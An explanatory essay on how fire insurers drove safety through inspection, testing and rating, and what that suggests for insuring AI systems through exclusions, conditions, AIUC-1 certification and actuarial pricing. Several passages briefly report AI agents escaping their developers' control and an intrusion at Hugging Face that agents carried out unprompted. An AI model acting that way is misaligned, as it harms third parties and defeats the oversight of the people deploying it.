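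In 1874, Henry Parmelee, who owned a piano factory in New Haven, patented an early automatic sprinkler, one that opens by itself when it gets hot. Today in Connecticut History's *A Piano Maker’s Play to Cut Insurance Rates Nets Him Millions* (2023) explains that he turned to invention after failing, like Allen, to negotiate a lower premium.

The mutuals were also slow to adopt sprinklers, and Atkinson admits that they gave them little or no attention before 1878. When he took up sprinklers in 1880, he relied on the experience of a few manufacturers who had installed them on their own initiative. Some of his fellow insurers were skeptical, and two opposed him outright. He told his colleagues that sprinklers had to become a condition of cover, whatever they cost, because he believed that bigger factories and faster machines would otherwise ruin the mutuals. It took ten years to get sprinklers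 into more than half of the mills and another ten to get them into the rest.

The companies enforced the rule partly by limiting cover. One owner had sprinklers in the rooms where workers handled loose cotton, but not in the weaving or engine rooms. The Boston company renewed his policies on condition that he extend the system, and cut the amount it would insure until he did. He signed a contract for the work, but six weeks before it was due to finish, a fire started at the engine and destroyed the mills. It was the largest single loss the mutuals had ever suffered, but the Boston company's share was much smaller than usual.

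Owners had some reason to hesitate over sprinklers, which by Atkinson's figures cost about 1% of the value of the property. He estimated that full protection would have cut the company's average yearly loss from 16.5 cents to about 10 cents per $100 insured, so the savings in fire damage would have taken about 15 years to cover the cost. This probably understates the benefit, because his average includes years when many mills already had sprinklers and leaves out the business a mill lost after a fire. Still, a discount based on those savings would have been small next to the cost, and the threat of losing cover gave owners a much stronger reason to install sprinklers.

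### How much of this was prevention?

The 16.5 cents is Atkinson's average for the company's first fifty years. Inspection does not account for the whole difference between that figure and the $1 deposit of 1850. The deposit was always meant to exceed the expected losses. The mutuals also chose their members, and by 1900 they covered only about 4% of the country's insured fire risks. Atkinson mentions a large, badly designed factory that burned soon after the company dropped it, so the company avoided the loss without preventing the fire.

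Technology was changing too. Electric light replaced kerosene lamps in most of the mills, and mineral oil replaced animal oils, which could make a heap of rags catch fire without a spark. The mutuals sped up some of these changes, though they did not develop electric light itself. Atkinson gives no loss rates for similar mills insured elsewhere, so he does not directly measure the mutuals' contribution.

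Atkinson's better evidence concerns particular hazards in mills that stayed insured. Losses from lanterns and bearings fell after the mutuals acted on them. Paper mills had burned far more often than other members' property, so the mutuals raised their rates until the owners rebuilt to a safer design. Over the next ten years, no paper mill cost the Boston company more than $5,000. Selection can't easily explain that, though Atkinson had every reason to pick his best examples.

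### Stock insurers, agents and rate agreements

Most American property owners bought their cover from stock insurers, which were slower to act. Their association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, appointed a committee in 1875 that praised the automatic sprinkler. According to Dana, the companies then took no further joint action for about ten years. They eventually offered discounts, which he calls the most powerful factor in the spread of sprinklers. Dana managed an insurers' inspection bureau and so had reason to favor the industry, which makes his account of the delay more convincing than his claim about the discounts.

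Stock insurers' sales commissions also discouraged fire prevention. Their local agents earned a percentage of the premium, so an agent who persuaded an owner to install sprinklers cut his own pay. At a 15% commission, for example, a dangerous warehouse paying $2,000 a year would earn him $300, while the same warehouse with sprinklers, paying $800, would earn him $120. Atkinson described the ordinary insurance business as "a system of betting that bad risks will not burn." The factory mutuals employed no agents and paid no commissions.

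Customers learned to meet insurers' requirements only for show. Makers of poor fire hose advised factory owners to hang up something cheap to satisfy the insurance inspector, and much of that hose turned out to be worthless.

Competition also made it hard for insurers to agree on rates. The historian Dalit Baranoff writes that 75 companies formed the National Board in 1866 to set uniform rates but had given up by 1870 because competition had returned. The Chicago fire of 1871 then bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business in the city, and policyholders there recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. The Boston fire a year later put another 32 companies out of business. A second attempt at national rates collapsed in the depression that followed. Local boards of agents finally managed to fix prices and keep them fixed in the 1880s.

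These boards were cartels. Many policyholders resented the higher prices, and by 1906, 19 states had passed laws against such agreements. But the boards also inspected buildings, pooled their data and drew up rating schedules that raised the price for defects, such as a missing fire door, and lowered it for improvements. Single companies had not done this. A big commercial building might have 20 or more insurers, each covering one or two thousand dollars. An insurer that paid for an inspection alone would have received perhaps a twentieth of the benefit, so it was rational for each to wait for another to pay.

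Insurers still use schedules of this kind. Universal Steel's *Bulletin 10* (2020) describes the one published by the Insurance Services Office, which supplies rating information to American insurers. A standard sprinkler system starts with 100 points and loses some for each deficiency, and the score affects the building's rate. The rate also depends on the building's construction, what the occupants do in it, and whether it has one water source or two.

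### Testing products at Underwriters Laboratories

An inspector can see that a ceiling has sprinklers but not whether they will open in a fire. *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* recounts that the factory mutuals set up their own laboratory in 1886, building on what inspectors had learned about the causes of fires. For stock insurers, local boards tested sprinklers separately and approved different devices in different parts of the country.

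William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 with insurers' money, at first to test electrical equipment. In 1901 it took over nearly all sprinkler testing for the stock companies, and the National Board paid most of its costs. The laboratory tested samples submitted by manufacturers and listed those that passed. Later, its staff also visited factories to check that goods on sale still matched the samples. Field inspectors then only had to look for a label.

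Under this arrangement, insurers did not each have to test every product. It also gave manufacturers a reason to improve their products, since buyers got no discount for a device without approval. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidy, which made the laboratory financially dependent on the companies whose products it judged.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the laboratory and insurers' later work on car safety as precedents for AI. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the AI insurance company that Trout works for. The laboratory is a good precedent. They also credit the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting. Baranoff describes the early American mutuals as outgrowths of volunteer fire companies, so some of that credit belongs to the firefighters.

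### Building codes and the grading of towns

Atkinson thought the mutual system was unsafe in crowded cities, because a careful owner could lose everything to a fire that started in a careless neighbor's building. A mill standing in its own yard was mostly at risk from fires that started inside the mill.

He once tried to stop the construction of a Boston building that he considered dangerous. He wrote the mayor several pages predicting how it would burn and how the fire would cross the street. The city's inspector agreed that it was dangerous but could not stop it, because the plans complied with the law. The owners built it and found tenants, although insurers charged very high rates. Seven years later a fire started in the building, destroyed the one opposite and killed several people. The high premiums had lowered the rent but had not prevented construction, and the people across the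 street had no say in what the owners, tenants and insurers agreed to.

Preventing that kind of fire required public law, which insurers tried to shape. After the Baltimore fire of 1904, the National Board began sending engineers to inspect cities' water mains, fire departments and buildings, and in 1905 it published a model building code for cities to adopt. The engineers couldn't make a city rebuild. In October 1905 they warned that San Francisco was overdue for a great fire and that only its fire department's vigilance had prevented one. Six months later an earthquake broke the water mains and much of the city burned.

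From 1916 the National Board scored towns on a common schedule. It gave the most weight to the water supply and the fire department, and less to alarms, building laws and the condition of buildings. The score put each town in one of ten classes, which insurers used in setting rates. A better class could lower premiums across the town, and a mayor could cite those savings to voters to justify buying a new fire engine.

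The Insurance Services Office runs the modern version, also with ten classes. Of the 100 basic points, 50 depend on the fire department, 40 on the water supply and 10 on emergency communications. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 exposed poor enforcement of building codes in Florida, and since 1995 the office has separately graded how well towns enforce their codes.

Nobody can say how much this improved safety, because while insurers were writing rules and rewarding towns for following them, cities were also laying bigger water mains, buying motorized pumps and building in steel and concrete for their own reasons. Baranoff credits construction and firefighting with ending the great city fires, and insurers' cooperation on rates with making sure that claims got paid. Policyholders recovered about 90% of what insurers owed them after the Baltimore and San Francisco fires, compared with 40% after the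 Chicago fire.

### Stronger roofs in Alabama

Recent evidence from Alabama allows a much better comparison. The Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, a research group funded by insurers, publishes a building standard called FORTIFIED. Its Roof level requires stronger fastening and a sealed roof deck, which keeps rain out if the shingles blow off. The Gold level also has requirements for doors, windows and walls, and for tying the roof to the foundation. An independent evaluator checks every requirement before a house gets its certificate.

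Hurricane Sally hit the Alabama coast in September 2020, where thousands of houses had a FORTIFIED certificate. In *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), the Alabama Department of Insurance and the Center for Risk and Insurance Research use data on 40,195 policies from 86 insurers, including 7,417 on FORTIFIED houses. About 26% of houses without a certificate had a claim, compared with 12% of those with the Roof certificate and 8% of those with the Gold certificate.

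This simple comparison can mislead because some houses faced more wind than others, and falling trees caused nearly half of all claims. The researchers therefore removed the tree claims and compared each FORTIFIED house with the nearest ordinary house within a quarter of a mile. They did the same for houses in towns where the building code had the same rules as FORTIFIED but ordinary code inspectors checked compliance.

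| Type of house | Houses compared | Share with a claim | Share of neighbors with a claim | Reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTIFIED Roof | 1,558 | 5% | 18% | 73% |
| Same roof rules, ordinary inspection | 6,411 | 12% | 18% | 34% |
| FORTIFIED Gold | 5,150 | 6% | 24% | 76% |
| Same Gold rules, ordinary inspection | 460 | 6% | 17% | 66% |

Claims on FORTIFIED houses were also smaller relative to the value of the house, by 15% for Roof and 24% for Gold. Insurers' losses per dollar of premium were about 70% lower on these houses than on their neighbors, even though the owners paid discounted premiums.

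The main weakness of this comparison is roof age. The first FORTIFIED houses were only about ten years old when Sally struck, and many of their neighbors must have had older roofs, but the researchers left that question for later reports. The houses under the copied codes help a little with this problem, because most of their roofs were also fairly new. They had about a third fewer claims than their neighbors, while certified roofs had almost three-quarters fewer. This suggests that the independent check is valuable, plausibly because shingles soon cover the nails and the seal, and an ordinary inspector may arrive too late to see them.

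At the Gold level, though, the advantage of certification mostly disappears. Only 27 of the 460 Gold-code houses had claims, so chance could explain much of this result. People who seek a certificate may also take better care of their houses. The study gives strong evidence that these houses suffered less damage and decent evidence that independent inspection was part of the reason.

Insurers seem to have caused only part of this. They paid for the research behind the standard, but many were skeptical of it before Sally, and Alabama law, rather than competition, requires them to cut the wind portion of the premium by 20% to 50%. The state has also given out about $86 million in grants to strengthen some 8,700 roofs.

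The discount alone would not have persuaded many people to replace a sound roof. Ordinary policyholders in the study paid $2,135 a year on average. Even if the whole premium had been for wind coverage, a 35% discount would save about $750 a year, and a typical $13,000 retrofit would take about 17 years to pay for itself. Someone who needs a new roof anyway pays perhaps 6% to 16% more for a FORTIFIED one, which the discount could repay in two or three years. Alabama now has more than 53,000 FORTIFIED houses, most of them built or retrofitted without a grant. The grants probably helped those owners too, by giving contractors a reason to learn the work.

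### Why inspection worked

The factory mutuals had many fires to learn from. The Boston company paid for 1,927 in fifty years, or about 39 a year. About 130 of them caused more than 80% of the damage, but large fires often started from the same trivial causes as small ones, so the company learned how to prevent large fires from its record of small ones. AI insurers will see many claims over botched refunds and false statements, but they will learn little from them about catastrophes if those have quite different causes.

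The hazards were also easy to see. Atkinson and his chief inspector once separately scored every insured mill from one to five, and their scores differed by two points on only one mill and by one point on fewer than ten. Everyone who looks at a blocked pipe or a shut valve sees the same defect, but two competent people can disagree about whether a model is safe enough to run a building. Auditors of AI systems would need to agree about as closely as Atkinson and his inspector did before an insurer could safely base a premium on their scores.

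Inspection was cheap relative to the property it protected because one visit covered a whole factory and several insurers shared the cost. FM, the mutuals' successor, now employs nearly 2,000 engineers, according to its *Our organization*. Inspection might also be cheap relative to what it protects in AI. Thousands of deployers use the same few models, so one thorough inspection of a developer could serve all of their insurers, provided the developer gives the inspectors access.

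The mutuals had time to develop safeguards because the technology they insured changed slowly. A mill fitted out in 1885 still had much the same hazards in 1890, so they could spend five years on a lantern and twenty on sprinklers. Even electric lighting, which caused frequent fires in its first year, soon became stable enough for the mutuals to write wiring rules that they never had to change in any important way. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an insurer that needed five years to find the right safeguard would finish after the model it was meant for had gone out of use.

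Even insured mill owners also had a lot to lose from a fire. The policy paid for the building and the stock, but customers went elsewhere while the owner rebuilt, and Atkinson thought the lost business often hurt more than the fire damage. Owners grumbled about the inspector, but they had their own reasons to prevent fires. When a developer's system floods a stranger's bookshop, the damage is to someone else's property, so the developer's insurer would have to provide more of the incentive to prevent it.

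## Writing conditions and exclusions for AI systems

Suppose the property company's liability insurance comes up for renewal in December 2026, and the underwriter learns that an AI system controls the sprinkler valves. The underwriter can leave the policy unchanged, exclude losses involving AI, or cover them only if the company takes certain precautions. The factory mutuals would have insisted on precautions. Most American insurers are leaving their policies unchanged for now, and many are getting permission to exclude AI later.

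### Silent cover

Most business policies don't mention AI because insurers drafted the wording before companies used much of it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI," according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). An ordinary general liability policy pays for accidental damage to other people's property, so if a flood ruined a bookshop's stock, the policy would pay whether a janitor or an AI model had opened the valves.

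Other policies may also cover AI losses by accident. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, suggests that directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims over executives' decisions, could apply if investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do. It adds that cyber or property insurance might cover a firm whose business stops because an AI logistics platform fails.

A policy that doesn't mention AI can also leave its holder unsure whether a claim will be paid. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are struggling to determine whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual policy definition of a cyber attacker. If a policy covers break-ins by a "person," its holder could have trouble claiming for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody told the agents to attack that company. American courts usually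 read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, but the policyholder may have to sue to get that reading.

Silent cover does little for safety because the insurer takes on the risk without assessing it. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that underwriters collected little data on how their customers used AI. The property company therefore pays the same premium whether or not anything stops the model from flooding the building. A flat premium like this also gave the developer in the earlier example no reason to buy its safeguard.

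About twenty years ago, insurers found that they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies that hadn't been priced to cover them. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. Lyons thinks they are now doing the same with AI, but faster.

### What the exclusions remove

The most influential exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, because many American insurers build their general liability policies on its forms. Its three generative AI exclusions became available in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to use them. The broadest, reprinted in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), removes coverage for physical injuries and damaged property "arising out of" generative AI. It does the same for "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy.

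| Form | Policy it changes | Flooded stock next door | False statement about another firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Still covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Products liability | Excluded | Never covered |

An underwriter who worries about chatbots defaming people but not about AI causing physical damage could choose CG 40 48. The third form matters most to companies that sell AI products. None of the three has much effect on coverage for cyberattacks, because general liability policies already exclude most lost data and purely financial harm.

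All three forms use the same definition. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses." Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* notes that Verisk adapted the wording from definitions used by governments and insurance regulators. A chatbot clearly qualifies, and the valve controller probably does too if it is a language model that reads sensor data and writes commands. If it is a small model that outputs a single number for water pressure, the property company could argue that a number isn't the kind of response the definition covers, and a court might agree.

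The words "arising out of" could exclude even more. Gallagher, an insurance broker, warns construction firms that the exclusion may apply when AI was only one of several causes. Suppose a chatbot drafts a shift plan, and a tired worker following it drops a pallet on a visitor. The insurer could argue the injury arose out of the plan. The form also doesn't require the policyholder to have used the AI, so the insurer might argue the same if a supplier used a model to write the software in a faulty forklift.

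W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, proposed a broad exclusion for policies covering executives' decisions and professional mistakes. It removes coverage for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. It also lists claims that a policyholder failed to detect content made with someone else's AI, or had poor internal rules and training on AI. An insurer that covered these failures of oversight could press its customers to correct them.

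*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that under Berkley's wording, an insurer can invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved. Claimants who want the insurer to pay therefore have a reason not to mention AI. The bookshop's lawyers could sue over badly maintained sprinklers and leave out the model, while the insurer would try to prove that the model caused the loss. Court records would then be a less reliable guide to which AI systems cause harm.

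Some of the other wording is careless. The Insurer (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence." Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, had defined generative AI as the content a tool produces rather than the tool itself. A policyholder can't tell from such wording which of its systems it needs to make safer.

### How common the exclusions are

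CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among those that have filed. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes coverage lawyer Alana McMullin, who expects many insurers to start using the exclusions soon. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as already moving from discussion to implementation.

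An approved filing only permits an insurer to use a clause. AIG has that permission but told regulators that it has no current plans to use it. Counting filings also misses some exclusions, because insurers in the US surplus lines market, which covers unusual risks, generally don't have to file their wording. The filings show that the industry is preparing to withdraw, but they are weak evidence of how many businesses have already lost cover.

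A widely used table can make insurers' withdrawal from AI risks look further along than it is. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, adapted the table from one by the broker Aon. It sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy, and cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. CSIS presents the table as showing that insurers are retreating, but most of those combinations would lack cover for any technology. Employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to pay for patent disputes. The table shows that a business needs several policies to cover its AI, but it doesn't show how much cover insurers have recently withdrawn.

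Insurers can also limit AI cover without excluding it. Some cyber and professional policies pay for AI losses only up to a small part of the policy's overall limit. A company with a $10 million policy and a $250,000 limit for AI would have to pay almost all of a serious AI loss itself.

### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover that names AI and attaches conditions. CSIS lists Munich Re, CFC, Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm Trout works for. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters now ask detailed questions about how a customer manages AI before offering cover.

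These policies pay for different things, which affects what they can do for safety. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgage applications before insuring its performance. If the seller promised that the tool would miss no more than 2% of bad applications and it missed 5%, a performance policy could pay for the shortfall without anyone proving negligence. The insurer has a good reason to test the tool, because it pays whenever the tool does worse than promised. But the money goes to the seller or its customer, not to applicants the tool wrongly rejected.

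Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's in 2025 that pays legal claims against its customers. The company said the policy covers systems whose performance falls below what Armilla measured at the outset, such as a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time when tested and later only 85%. This trigger leaves a gap, because a model that works exactly as measured can still give one terrible answer in ten thousand, and the person harmed may have a strong claim. An underwriter who wants to prevent such harm has to cover it, because otherwise the policy will reward only steady performance.

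The specialist policies are also small. CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The top of that range would only just cover the $50 million loss in the running example, and several claims already under way against AI companies are far larger. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it, though their answers didn't commit them to paying.

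#### Conditions for the office block

If the underwriter covers the property company's AI, a condition that the company "use AI responsibly" would be nearly useless, because nobody could establish after a flood whether it had. A better condition would require a mechanical shut-off that limits the flow of water and that the model can't override. An engineer could check the shut-off in an afternoon, and it would work even if the model had a fault that nobody understood.

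Another condition could require the company to keep logs that the model can't access, which would help the insurer recover money from the developer after a flood. A third could require the company to tell the insurer when the developer replaces the model. This condition is harder to keep because the developer may update its model without much notice. A stricter condition that forbids any change could leave the company running an old version with known security flaws.

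Insurers often learn whether a customer met a condition only after a loss. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to an electronics maker, International Control Services. The company had stated in its application that it required a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had used this protection only on its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. An insurer that relies on questionnaires can avoid paying a claim this way, but only after the attack has happened. If the attack had harmed someone else, the cancellation would also have left that person with a poorer defendant to sue.

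### The AIUC-1 standard

In 2025, AIUC published AIUC-1, a standard for companies that sell AI agents to other businesses. An outside auditor checks whether an agent meets the standard, and AIUC promotes repeated outside testing in addition to document reviews. AIUC says certification makes an agent safer and easier to insure, but it also sells the insurance, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

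The standard sorts its controls into six groups. Most companies that seek a certificate build their agents on another company's model, so they are deployers.

| Controls | Who has to act | Could a box-ticking firm pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy: what data the agent collects, keeps and reveals | Mostly the deployer | Yes on written policies, less easily on tests for leaks |
| Security: resisting manipulation and limiting the agent's access | Both | Not easily, if outsiders choose the attacks |
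| Safety: preventing harmful or off-topic output | Both | Possibly, if the firm decides which harms count |
| Reliability: preventing invented facts and wrong actions | Both | Possibly, if the test questions are easy |
| Accountability: named managers, failure plans, supplier checks and logs | Mostly the deployer | Yes, except that an auditor can test the logs |
| Society: preventing use in cyberattacks or mass harm | Mostly the developer | Yes, if the auditor accepts the developer's assurances |

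Controls on an agent's actions are the most useful for preventing the flood. A deployer has to restrict unsafe tool calls, which are commands an agent sends to other software or equipment. For example, the seller of the heating system could limit how many valves the model can open, and an auditor could test that limit by trying to make the model open more. A firm that had only written a policy would fail that test.

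A firm can easily fake accountability by naming a responsible manager who has no power to stop a release, or by writing a failure plan that nobody has rehearsed. These documents have some value, because a manager whose name is on the plan may take it more seriously, and a lawyer can later ask why nobody followed it. But an auditor who finds every document in order still knows little about what the AI agent will do.

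The table also shows the standard's limited reach over developers. A deployer can filter a model's output and restrict its access, but it can't retrain the model, inspect how the developer handles warnings, or stop the developer from releasing a more dangerous model to others. The deployer is supposed to check its suppliers, but a small firm that sends a questionnaire to OpenAI has no obvious way to verify the answers. AIUC-1 could put real pressure on developers if many deployers needed a certificate and some models consistently failed the tests. The factory mutuals brought about changes in lubricating oil in roughly this way.

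Whether auditors stay strict will depend partly on who loses money when a certified AI agent causes harm. If AIUC or an insurer working with it pays a large part of the loss, a lax audit is expensive. If AIUC earns mainly from certificates and commissions, its incentives are closer to those of the insurance agents whose pay fell when an owner installed sprinklers. The standard is too new for anyone to have compared certified and uncertified AI agents, as Alabama did for roofs, so buyers are judging it by whether its tests look sensible.

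### What developers carry themselves

The largest developers buy insurance, but not enough for the claims they face. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged by Aon. But *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes another person familiar with the policy who put the figure much lower. Everyone the newspaper asked agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

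Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds rather than from insurance. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive can buy reinsurance and help a company set money aside. But unless the captive passes the risk on, the developer's owners still pay for the loss, and no independent party has a reason to inspect the developer.

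Anthropic disclosed more in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm that AI incidents could cause. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a stronger warning that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover such harm.

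Companies warn about almost everything in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over a risk left out. Anthropic's warning is therefore poor evidence that it thinks a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about its insurance, since the company knows what cover it has been able to buy.

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses, and developers commonly give one to customers accused of copyright infringement. Because insurance is always capped, Anthropic could owe more under these indemnities than its insurance covers, which gives it a strong incentive to avoid the harms they cover. For most other harms, developers' standard contracts shift the cost back to the customer.

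By October 2026 insurers were also preparing for claims over AI agents that escape their developers' control. A *Financial Times* report, as summarized in Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), put the expected claims in the millions of dollars and described growing concern in the industry that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei might be held responsible for what their models do. Claims of a few million dollars are small for companies this large. A lawsuit against a chief executive personally could get more attention from management than a larger one against the company, but directors' and officers' insurance exists largely to protect executives from such lawsuits. If insurers added Berkley's exclusion to those policies, executives would depend on the company's own promise to cover their costs.

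### Would an exclusion make anyone more careful?

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" and should instead cover it with conditions. LawAI, a legal research group, says insurers who cover a risk can profit from longer-term safety research, such as work on car headlights. An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to inspect its customers or pay for such research.

The opposite argument is based on moral hazard. A company that loses its cover has to pay for its own accidents, so it has more reason to prevent them. This seems right for a large company facing a moderate loss, but less convincing as the loss grows.

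Suppose the property company has $5 million of assets and a court would make it pay for any damage to its neighbors. It can buy the mechanical shut-off for $5,000 a year, which would halve the chance of a flood. The table shows how much the company itself would save each year by buying the shut-off, before subtracting the $5,000.

| Terms of the policy | $1 million flood, 2% yearly chance | $20 million flood, 0.1% yearly chance |
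|---|---|---|
| Silent cover at a flat premium | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI excluded | $10,000 | $2,500 |

Both floods cause $20,000 of expected harm a year, so the shut-off is worth buying in either case. The exclusion gives the company a reason to buy it for the smaller flood but not for the larger one, because the company is judgment-proof for a loss that large. Full cover on condition that the company installed the shut-off would solve the problem, but, like the $20 million developer earlier, the company would probably go without insurance unless a lender, a landlord or a large customer required it.

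Compared with silent cover, then, exclusions could easily make some deployers more careful. CSIS's warning that exclusions remove the insurer as an inspector is less persuasive here, because insurers that barely ask about AI weren't inspecting it. But exclusions do remove their reason to start. That matters most in cases like the larger flood, where the threat of bearing its own losses doesn't make a deployer more careful.

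For the exclusion to give the company a stronger incentive to be careful, the company must also know that it has lost its cover. CSIS thinks the gap between the insurance businesses believe they have and what they actually have grows with each renewal. A firm that discovers the exclusion after the flood had no more reason to be careful beforehand than it had under the silent policy. A firm that notices in time may decide not to use the AI at all. That would prevent the flood, but it would also prevent deployments whose benefits exceed their risks, which is CSIS's main concern.

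Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, says AI exclusions may be negotiable. It quotes one from an actual policy that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" the customer's alleged use of generative AI. The property company could offer to install the shut-off and keep the logs if the underwriter restored cover for water damage, and the underwriter would then have to send someone to inspect the valves.

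## Collecting loss data and setting a price

Once someone has inspected the property company's valves, the underwriter has to use the findings to set a price. A fair discount for a mechanical shut-off depends on how often AI-run sprinkler systems flood buildings, what the floods cost, and how much difference the shut-off makes. Nobody yet has comparable figures for most AI systems.

In 2025 the Geneva Association checked generative AI against nine criteria that insurers have long used to judge whether they can insure a new risk. According to CSIS, the technology failed three outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can find out about the customer. CSIS considers the lack of information about customers the most basic failure, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

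### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer first needs a unit of exposure, the quantity it bases its price on. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open textbook for actuaries, lists car-years for private cars, payroll for workplace injuries and the number of doctors for medical malpractice. A good unit rises and falls with the risk, is easy to check, and is hard for the customer to manipulate. For the office block, the unit could be one building for one year.

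Multiplying the yearly frequency of claims by their average size gives the expected claims per unit, or pure premium. If 2% of such buildings flood each year and the average claim costs $1 million including legal fees, the pure premium is $20,000. Suppose the insurer also spends $1,000 a year on running the policy, pays 20% of the premium in commission and taxes, and wants 5% of it as profit. Leaving aside investment income, the premium is

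(pure premium + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

= ($20,000 + $1,000) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = $28,000.

The 2% estimate may be wrong. If the insurer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, its expected claims are still $20,000 per building, but it could lose money on every building it covers, so it will want to charge extra for that risk. Adding $6,000 to the top line brings the premium to $36,000. Losses that hit many buildings at once would justify a further charge.

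The shut-off costs $5,000 a year and halves the chance of a flood. If the underwriter accepts this, the pure premium falls to $10,000 and the premium to about $22,700, so the shut-off easily pays for itself. But the underwriter would need a lot of data to confirm the halving from claims alone. Suppose the insurer follows 1,000 buildings with the shut-off and 1,000 without it for a year, and sees 10 floods in the first group and 20 in the second. Even if the shut-off did nothing, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would turn up about one time in ten.

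### How many claims are enough?

Actuaries use the word credibility for the weight an insurer gives its own record. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the basic formula:

estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × other information,

where *Z* is between 0 and 1. The other information might be last year's rate or the experience of similar customers.

If claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. An insurer that expects *n* claims will then typically be off by about √*n*, which is a fraction 1/√*n* of the total. One common standard gives an insurer's record full weight when it has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true frequency. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, this requires

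1.645 / √*n* = 0.05, so *n* = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

At a 2% flood rate, that means about 54,000 building-years. Even then the insurer would know only how often floods happen. Claims also vary in size, and if their standard deviation is twice the average claim, the insurer needs five times as many claims, or 5,410, to rely fully on its own record of total cost.

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims can give its record partial weight. Under the square-root rule, that weight, *Z*, is √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is the number of claims. Suppose the insurer expected a 2% flood rate, based on ordinary plumbing, but has seen 12 floods in 300 building-years, a rate of 4%. Its record gets a weight of about 11%, so its new estimate is only about 2.2%.

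That adjustment seems too small. If the true rate were 2%, 300 building-years would produce 12 or more floods only about 2% of the time. The square-root rule keeps prices stable, which is useful when the other information is good. Here that information is a guess based on plumbing, so the insurer has reason to give its own flood data more weight. Mahler and Dean also describe methods that choose the weight by minimizing the expected error, and these would move the price further when the starting guess is poor.

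An insurer with no claims can't conclude much either. Even after 300 policy-years without a loss, a yearly rate of about 1% is quite possible, because that rate would produce three losses on average but still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. The developer in the running example had a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take 150 loss-free policy-years, or 15 years for a group of ten developers, and they would replace their models many times in that period.

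### What car insurers did with pooled claims

Car insurers dealt with the shortage of data by pooling what they had. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has collected claims by make and model since 1972. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the affiliate now receives data from companies with more than 85% of the US private car insurance market.

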